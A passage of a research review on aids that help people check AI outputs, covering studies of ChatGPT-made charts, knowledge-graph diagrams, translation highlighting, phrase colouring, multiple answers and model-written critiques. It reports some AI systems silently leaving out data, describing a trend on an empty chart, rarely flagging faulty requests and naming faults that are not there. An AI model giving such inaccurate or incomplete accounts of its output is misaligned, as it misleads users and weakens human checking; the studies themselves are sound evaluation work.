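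Lee and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as circular. The user needs to check the chart because it is an AI output, but the chart is also the evidence for checking the AI's description of it. A physician who compares an AI summary with a patient's notes doesn't have this problem, because the AI didn't write the notes. Users need evidence that doesn't depend on the chart, such as the original data or a separately calculated figure. Even then, as Lee and colleagues point out, agreement between two calculations shows only that they are consistent. For example, two calculations of total budgets could agree and still not answer a question about typical films.

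### Repairs and decisions

Participants who noticed a problem often couldn't get ChatGPT to fix it. Of their 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart easier to read, 11 failed. One participant asked for a small adjustment and said it "completely wrecked the entire chart". Another asked ChatGPT to put two variables on different axes of a scatterplot, which made the chart unusable. ChatGPT could redraw the whole chart after each request, so fixing one thing could break another.

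ChatGPT rarely warned participants about problems. It identified a problem in only 8 of the 32 requests that the researchers considered faulty or ambiguous, and in none of the 42 charts that were unusable or hard to use. For 30 of those charts, it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional. It added suggestions to 157 of its 174 responses, so participants had little reason to treat any one of them as a sign that something was wrong.

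The researchers then clustered the sessions by how much participants had decided for themselves. In 23 "delegator" sessions, participants never specified a chart's design or questioned the output. In the other 37 sessions, labeled "decision-maker", participants did at least one of these.

| | Delegator sessions | Decision-maker sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Ended after the first prompt | 65% | 8% |
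| Faulty or ambiguous requests, per prompt | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Unusable charts, per chart | 0 | 0.15 |
| Unrequested interpretations, per response | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Inconsistent analysis decisions, per response | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Design flaws, per chart | 1.33 | 1.59 |

The difference in design flaws could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.78). Both groups' figures are below the overall average of 1.89 given elsewhere in the paper, so the researchers must have calculated them differently. Participants who took more control did not get charts with fewer flaws, and all 22 unusable charts appeared in their sessions. When participants left decisions to ChatGPT, it added more of its own interpretations and analysed the data less consistently.

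Delegating is not necessarily safer. Delegators usually stopped after one request, and 18 of the 22 unusable charts appeared later in the conversation. A participant who meant to leave everything to ChatGPT might also start asking questions after seeing a bad chart, and those questions would help put the session in the decision-maker group. Six participants had sessions of both kinds, so the labels describe sessions rather than types of people.

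These failures are partly specific to the version of ChatGPT that participants used. The researchers sent the same 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither produced an unusable chart. Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 design flaws and Claude's 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first charts. But Claude often left out data points without mentioning it. It also described "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty chart that had failed to load. Missing cars in a neat scatterplot are much harder to notice than an empty chart, so better-looking charts could leave users with fewer visible reasons to check.

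### Diagrams meant to expose errors

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes diagrams designed to help people judge whether an AI's answer is right. The diagrams are part of LinkQ, a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as things and the relations between them, such as a film linked to a person by "directed by". A language model turns the user's question into a database query. LinkQ displays the query as a small network, lists the database entries it refers to, and shows which stage of the process the system has reached.

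Fourteen practitioners tried LinkQ while thinking aloud. All worked in AI and data science with a focus on cybersecurity, and eight rated themselves as highly experienced with knowledge graphs. The researchers told them LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, showed them a question it handled badly, and put caution icons next to text from the language model. The researchers deliberately included questions LinkQ tended to get wrong.

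Participants still often trusted the wrong answers, and some invented reasons to believe them. LinkQ gave one participant *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for best picture in 2023. The participant remembered that the film was old but thought its recent sequel might have won. On a question in the participants' own field, LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, and another participant thought this made sense because Google probably supports the browser well.

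The experts in knowledge graphs were more careful than the others, but this didn't always prevent mistakes. They studied the network diagram and tended to believe the answer if the query had the structure they expected. One was certain that the answer would be correct before running the query. The diagram could show that the query was sensible, but a sensible query can still refer to the wrong database entry. Participants' favourite diagram showed the stages of the process, which look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

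Li and colleagues believe that the diagrams contributed to this overreliance, and participants' comments support this view. However, nobody used LinkQ without the diagrams, so the experiment can't show that they raised trust. The researchers also don't report how many wrong answers participants accepted. Some participants did check well. Seven opened the linked database pages, and five looked up related facts, such as whether the singer Fergie appeared in the cast of *Poseidon*. These checks gave them evidence about the answer itself, which a diagram of the process doesn't provide. Still, diagrams, repeated warnings and technical expertise together did not prevent overreliance.

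### Does a literacy score predict who finds errors?

If visualization literacy helps people catch errors, people who score higher on visualization literacy tests such as VLAT or CALVI should find more errors in AI-written chart descriptions. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

Lee and colleagues selected participants for *Vibe Visualizing* who lacked visualization training, but didn't measure their visualization literacy, so the study can't fill the gap. People learn to read simple charts at school and from the news, so someone without training may still read them well. *Characterizing Data Visualization Literacy* (Beschi, Falessi and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier review that separates experts from non-experts by their knowledge of visualization, the subject, mathematics and the task. Two participants could both lack visualization training but differ widely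 in the other three kinds of knowledge. For example, an engineering student who has never made a chart in Excel might see at once why an average and a total give different trends.

The study found that people without training ran into these problems and seldom tried to verify the data, but it had no trained group for comparison, so it can't show that lack of training was the reason. Trained people might also accept a chart without checking when the task is a role-play about films and nothing depends on the result. The study also excluded anyone who had made charts in Excel, so the participants probably had less experience than many office workers who now ask an AI for charts.

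A fairly simple direct test would have participants take both VLAT and CALVI and then judge chart descriptions, some with planted errors. Half the charts would be well formed and half misleading. If the argument about axes is right, VLAT scores should predict sensitivity (d′) mainly for the well-formed charts, and CALVI scores should matter more for the misleading ones. About 85 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3. The researchers would also need to measure subject knowledge, because someone who knows the film industry may reject a false trend without reading the chart closely.

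The closest evidence from people is about chart titles. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019), in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, showed people charts whose titles either emphasized something other than the chart's most prominent message or contradicted the chart. More people noticed bias when the title contradicted the chart, but most still considered the visualization impartial. The main message people later recalled matched the title more often than the chart.

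This suggests that a reader who sees a chart beside a confident AI description may remember the description, even if the chart contradicts it. But the experiment didn't ask people to find errors, so its results are better evidence about ordinary reading than about deliberate checking. Someone could notice that a title was wrong and still reasonably call the chart itself impartial. People also tend to glance at titles, whereas a person asked to check a description will presumably compare it with the chart.

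### Asking a model to check the chart

A user who can't judge a chart could ask another AI model to do it. Seto and colleagues tested three late-2025 models on this task and on ordinary chart reading. For the reading test, they made new charts and questions modelled on VLAT's 53 so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. They asked each question 120 times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the general public on 40 of the 53 questions, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did better on 47. The comparison is approximate because the public had answered the original questions.

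For the second task, the researchers showed the models 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected versions with the misleading element removed. The models received a list of misleading elements with definitions and had to name all that applied, or none. The table gives each model's reading score and the average number of elements it wrongly named per chart, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model | Chart-reading score | Wrong elements per misleading chart | Wrong elements per corrected chart |
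|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1% | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 1.82 | 2.19 |

The researchers had expected the better chart readers to be better at spotting misleading elements, but Claude had the lowest reading score and identified them best. Its reading score was low partly because it often gave a long explanation instead of a single letter, and the scoring program marked some of its correct answers as wrong. With only three models, the reversed order could also be a coincidence. Still, Gemini read charts very well but named about two nonexistent faults per corrected chart on average.

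Some of these false alarms are debatable, because the most common one, that a chart was too small, is partly a matter of opinion. The experiment also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. But a person without visualization training who gets a list of two or three supposed faults has to decide which are real, and that takes the knowledge they hoped to get from the model.

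The models do even worse on charts that people have shared online. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, gave 16 models 2,336 charts from tweets about COVID-19, half of which earlier researchers had labelled misleading. They told the models only that each chart might or might not mislead. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached a Matthews correlation of 0.231 with the labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since half the charts were labelled misleading, it was right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the charts misled through their choice of dates or countries, or through the argument in the tweet. Labelling such charts takes judgment, and some of the labels may be wrong.

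Seto and colleagues suggest using the models' reading skill to compare charts with the data behind them. This would supply evidence from outside the chart and could catch a wrong value or a missing group of cars. It wouldn't settle the disagreement over film budgets, because both charts matched the data. For that, someone has to know whether the investor cares about the cost of a typical film or the whole industry's spending.

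## Highlights, side-by-side comparison and AI critiques as aids to readers

Software can also point out what deserves a closer look and let the reader judge. Web searches, lists of common errors and answers broken into steps all helped readers to some extent. Researchers have tested other aids, which mark the words where two texts differ, colour phrases by how accurate they seem, show several answers together, or attach objections written by another model.

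As with warnings, a rise in hits means little without the change in false alarms, which not every experiment measured.

### Marking where a text and its translation differ

Like a summary, a translation should accurately convey its source's meaning, and a reader can check it by comparing the two texts. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) presents software that highlights where a translation and its source differ in meaning.

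The software uses a language model to score how closely two sentences match. It pairs phrases that seem to correspond, deletes one pair at a time and scores what is left. If the score rises sharply, the deleted phrases probably contained a difference, so the software highlights them in both texts. It favours short phrases, and it repeats the process until no deletion helps or the model rates the remaining text as equivalent.

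In one of the paper's examples, a song is a "national anthem" in the English sentence but a patriotic song in the French. The English also includes the phrase "for many years", which has no counterpart in the French. The software can also delete such unmatched phrases, so it can highlight what one text includes and the other omits. Few other aids can reveal omissions this way. But a summary is meant to leave out most of its source, so the software would probably highlight too much of the source to be useful.

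To test the highlights, the researchers gave bilingual speakers 50 English translations of Portuguese texts. Thirty of these had no serious error. Ten had errors from an existing test set, such as an invented phrase or a passage still in Portuguese. The researchers made the other ten by changing a word or two to reverse the meaning, for example by replacing "benefits" with "harms". Each person judged 25 translations, and some people saw highlights while others did not. (The paper reports 40 participants, but five judgments per translation in each group would require only 20.)

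People who saw the highlights found significantly more of the serious errors. The clearest gain was for reversed meanings, which people without highlights often missed completely. Highlights did not significantly improve results for the errors from the test set. Participants usually noticed those without help, but some rated them as minor, and the scoring counted only errors rated as major.

Precision, the share of flags that were right, did not change significantly. This result is better than it sounds, as a hypothetical example shows. Each participant saw 10 faulty translations and 15 sound ones.

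| | Faulty ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Precision | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 6 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 75% | 1.36 |
| Better at telling them apart | 9 of 10 | 3 of 15 | 75% | 2.12 |
| Only more suspicious | 9 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 56% | 1.37 |

A reader who only became more suspicious would catch more errors but with lower precision. If a reader catches more errors and precision holds steady, the reader has become better at telling faulty texts from sound ones, even if false alarms rise a little. But with so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate fall in precision.

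An earlier experiment in the same paper used subtler differences, such as "a senior role" in place of "the title of executive producer". Twelve people judged English–French pairs and twelve judged English–Spanish pairs. Highlights improved both recall and precision, but the significance threshold was a lenient p = .10. Agreement between participants also rose, from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish. Higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since people who follow the same highlights will agree more even if the highlights are wrong.

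Some of the highlights were wrong. On a separate set of English–French sentences, people had marked as different only 58% of the English words the software highlighted. Participants in the Portuguese experiment complained of false positives, and some worried they would pay less attention to unhighlighted text. The researchers didn't report separate hit rates for errors the software failed to highlight, which would have tested that worry.

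### Word patterns across many outputs

People who choose or adjust an AI system often have to compare whole sets of outputs. If a hospital changes the instructions for its summarizing tool, for example, someone has to find out what else changed. Reading a few summaries from before and after is unreliable because a model can word its output differently every time.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotlight, a method that looks for words occurring systematically more often in one set of texts than in the other. Spotlight uses a search program called Premise, which is based on data compression. Roughly, Premise keeps a group of words if recording that group makes the two sets of texts shorter to describe. Chance differences save too little space to be kept.

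In one demonstration, the researchers asked the model Llama 2 for 500 stories about a doctor and another 500 about "Dr. Smith". Spotlight returned the pattern "He, he" for the second set. The researchers counted 499 men among the 500 Dr. Smiths, compared with 132 among the unnamed doctors. Someone who read only one story about a male Dr. Smith would have had no reason to suspect this pattern.

The researchers then tested whether such patterns help people, with 47 participants from Prolific, most of whom had never programmed. Each participant compared two groups of ten short texts about a doctor and two groups about a harvest. In the first task, the doctor's gender differed between the groups. In the second, the farmer grew corn in one group and maize and beans in the other. Participants saw the relevant pattern for one task but not for the other.

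Without the pattern, fewer than 60% of people found the gender difference and only 25% found the difference in crops. Significantly more people found each difference with the pattern (p < .05 for gender and p < .01 for crops). The groups had 24 and 23 people, so for the crop result to reach that level, at least 14 of the 23 who saw the pattern (about 61%) must have found the difference.

The harvest texts differed systematically only in their crops, but 54% of readers without the pattern and 43% of those with it reported differences that weren't there, such as farm size or the use of machinery. This 11-point drop is much smaller than the rise of at least 36 points in correct reports, and in groups of this size it could easily be chance.

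With the pattern "maize, beans", readers know exactly where to look and can confirm the difference in seconds. The pattern provides no evidence about farm size or machinery. Participants also knew there might be several differences, and nobody had told them the pattern covered them all, so someone who had confirmed the crops could reasonably report the machinery too.

Hedderich and colleagues suggest telling users when there are no other significant differences. This would probably reduce the false finds, but it would be risky in practice because Premise missed some of the rarer differences in the researchers' own tests. Also, no participant saw a misleading pattern, so the experiment shows that people can use correct patterns but not whether they can recognize misleading ones.

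### Colouring phrases by estimated accuracy

Another approach is to colour every phrase of an answer on a scale from red (probably wrong) to green (probably right). *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees from a range of jobs and countries. The scores that set the colours are called "factuality scores", but they measure whether the answer matches its source, so a low score indicates a faithfulness error.

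Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had appeared in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. Participants rated the plain answer and then rated it in six designs. Some designs coloured everything, some coloured only the doubtful parts and some added numbers. Each type had one version that scored phrases and one that scored individual words or names. The second experiment used questions about medicine and human resources.

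The table shows average ratings for the designs that coloured everything.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Plain answer | Phrases coloured | Words coloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 | 3.62 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 | 3.34 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 | 4.72 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 | 4.23 |

Colours raised trust in both experiments, and participants liked the coloured phrases best. Coloured phrases made checking feel significantly easier, but only in the first experiment. In the second, coloured words made checking feel significantly harder, perhaps because the longer answers had many more coloured words.

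These ratings don't measure accuracy, since participants didn't have to find any errors. Participants also always rated the plain answer first and then saw the same text six more times, so they had several chances to compare the answer with its source before they rated the colours.

The rise in trust is hard to interpret, because people were rating their trust in the AI system that had written the answer, and the colours showed that much of the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues found that trust rose among people who had thought the plain answer inaccurate and fell among the others. They suggest that colours may bring trust closer to the right level. However, people who first give very low or very high ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, which would produce the same pattern even if the colours had no effect.

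#### When the colours are wrong

The colours in these experiments were close to ideal. In the first, the researchers assigned the scores by hand. In the second, they put errors into a correct answer and used software to compare each part with the original wording. A system in real use would have no correct answer for comparison, so it would sometimes colour an error green or a correct phrase red.

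An error in green may be harder to notice than one in plain text. Let s be the share of errors that the software colours red, h_r the reader's hit rate for those errors, and h_g the hit rate for errors in green. The overall hit rate is then

H = s × h_r + (1 − s) × h_g

Suppose a reader finds half of the errors in a plain text. When software colours suspect phrases red and the rest green, the same reader checks the red phrases closely and finds 90% of the errors there, but skims the green ones and finds only 10%. If the software colours 80% of the errors red, the reader finds 74% of all errors. If it colours only 40% red, the reader finds 42%, which is fewer than without colours. At these rates, the colours help only if the software marks more than half of the errors red.

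Highlighting correct phrases in red causes a different problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 phrases are wrong, and the software highlights 80% of the wrong phrases and 10% of the correct ones. The reader sees 135 red phrases, of which only 40 are wrong. Checking each of them against the source takes the reader some time, but deleting them all would remove 95 correct statements.

The average hit rate also doesn't show which errors turn green. In the invented amlodipine summary, the wrong placebo figure differs from the source by one digit, so software that measures similarity could easily give it a high score. The sentence about blood vessels is true but has no support in the passage, so it might turn red. The missing sentence about swollen ankles would have no colour because it isn't in the summary. A doctor who relied on the colours might therefore delete a harmless addition and send out a summary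 with the two more serious errors.

### Several answers to the same question

Readers who see only one answer can't tell whether the model would say the same thing again. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested whether disagreement between answers makes people more careful. The study asked 252 participants, all from the US or UK, which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They answered before reading one, two or three passages adapted from ChatGPT's output. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up.

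Participants who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, and some commented that they couldn't tell which passage to trust. As a group, they also switched to the AI's answer less often. The table covers people whose own answer had differed from the one that all or most of the passages gave.

| Passages | Switched when the AI's main answer was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
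| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and then saw only wrong passages, 18 abandoned it. When one of the three passages supported the right answer, 5 of 16 kept it. But disagreement among the passages reduced switching just as much when most of them were right, so it made participants less likely to change their answers without making them better at judging when they should.

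Without a source to check, some people chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that fitted what they already believed. People also did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong. Disagreement between passages would probably be more useful to readers who could then check a reliable source.

The effect on comprehension is less clear. After reading the passages, participants answered three questions about the topic. Average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or not. Lee and colleagues found a benefit of about 0.13 standard deviations only after adjusting for other factors, including how many passages were correct. The benefit was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

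The researchers think that noticing a conflict made people read more carefully, and some comments support this. But the benefit was limited to the main question and a question about a detail that depended on it. Two passages did not help with a detail that was the same in every passage, although more careful reading should have helped there too. In simulations based on the data, two passages helped more as the AI became more accurate, even though accurate answers conflict less often. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reading the same information twice.

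The experiment also used a single question and passages the researchers had edited to conflict. In real use, this aid works only if the model's errors vary. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, two answers will both be wrong only 4% of the time. If the model instead gets the same fifth of questions wrong every time, both answers will be wrong 20% of the time and will usually agree. Their agreement could make readers more confident in a mistake.

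### Critiques written by another model

A model can also write an explanation of what may be wrong with a summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained a model to write short critiques. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game. Nothing in the summary suggested a game, so the reader would have had to look at the story again to notice the omission.

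The participants were paid workers who had also written examples for training the model. They read a summary and as much of the source as they needed, then listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people trying to hide a flaw.

Workers found the deliberately hidden flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries then judged whether the workers' other objections were valid. They accepted 71% of the objections made with the model's help and 73% of those made without it, so at first glance the critiques did not make the objections noticeably less reliable.

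However, workers also made more invalid objections with help. Valid objections rose from 0.62 per misleading summary without help to 0.96 with it, an increase of 55%. The shares above imply that invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, an increase of roughly 70%.

The experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate, because every summary in this comparison had a flaw. For summaries written by the model, the share that workers criticized rose from 54% to 78% when they saw AI critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticism was surely deserved, but nobody had established which of these summaries were sound. The instructions also rewarded finding as many flaws as possible, so workers had little reason to reject a doubtful critique. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used.

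One clear advantage of the critiques over colours was that most of them concerned missing content. But a list of critiques can still be incomplete. When Saunders and colleagues had the model choose the better of two summaries, its numerical scores led to better choices than its written critiques did. This suggests the model could detect some flaws it didn't mention in its critiques.

In *STORYSUMM*, the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found the largest number of faulty summaries, but they also wrongly flagged 15 of the 36 sound ones (42%). Persuasive but wrong critiques can therefore lead reviewers to reject many sound summaries, at least when the reviewers aren't experts.

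### Evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined which parts of an AI's help cause this damage. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and asked people recruited through Prolific to check each one by searching online. They also built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

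The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised human accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

By these figures, someone who always accepted the automated checker's verdict would do better than most people on the whole set but about 11 points worse than the human majority on the difficult sentences. Those are the sentences people are most likely to want help with.

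The researchers tried ten versions of the checker's output on the difficult sentences. People relied on the checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people judged the difficult sentences with this kind of help and the checker judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help. That increase implies that accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose to roughly 85%.

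*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger for critiques. A rater given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, in which case the human check adds nothing. With quotations, the reader still has to make a judgment, although a biased selection could mislead them.

Critiques may also make readers' mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to establish an effect, and the closer ratings might be better. But if a shared critique directs two readers to the same flaws, the second reader adds less to what the first one found.

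### What each aid asks of the reader

None of these experiments recruited people for their knowledge of the subject, so the results don't show how much the aids would help a physician or a sales manager. The aids require different things of readers, and subject knowledge would help with some aids more than others.

| Aid | What the reader needs | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted differences | Both texts and the ability to read them closely | Text without highlights matches |
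| Word patterns | Many outputs and an idea of what the words mean | No other difference matters |
| Colours | The source, to check the colours | Green phrases are right |
| Several answers | Enough knowledge, or a source, to choose between them | The model's errors vary |
| Critiques | The source and the skill to judge an objection | The list is complete |
| Quotations and search results | The skill to judge evidence | The selection is fair |

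Highlighted differences probably demand the least subject knowledge. A reader can see that "harms" has replaced "benefits" without knowing the topic. A cardiologist would have a greater advantage with critiques, because she could tell a serious objection from a trivial one. She would also be better at choosing between two conflicting answers. Her expertise would help less with colours if they led her to skip the green phrases, because she can't apply it to text she hasn't read.

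Every entry in the last column concerns what the aid leaves out. Readers can check a highlight, a red phrase or an objection against the source, but to check whether the software has missed something they have to read the rest of the text, which is the work the aid was supposed to save. One compromise is to read the text before turning the aid on, but this saves less time, and the dermatology physicians who answered before seeing the AI's sources still gave up some of their correct answers.

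The right aid can also change as the reader improves. Jain and colleagues found that, as people got better with practice at checking facts, even the quotations and search results stopped helping, and the versions that steered people towards a verdict made them less accurate. An organization that tests an aid on new staff would have to test it again once those staff have some experience.
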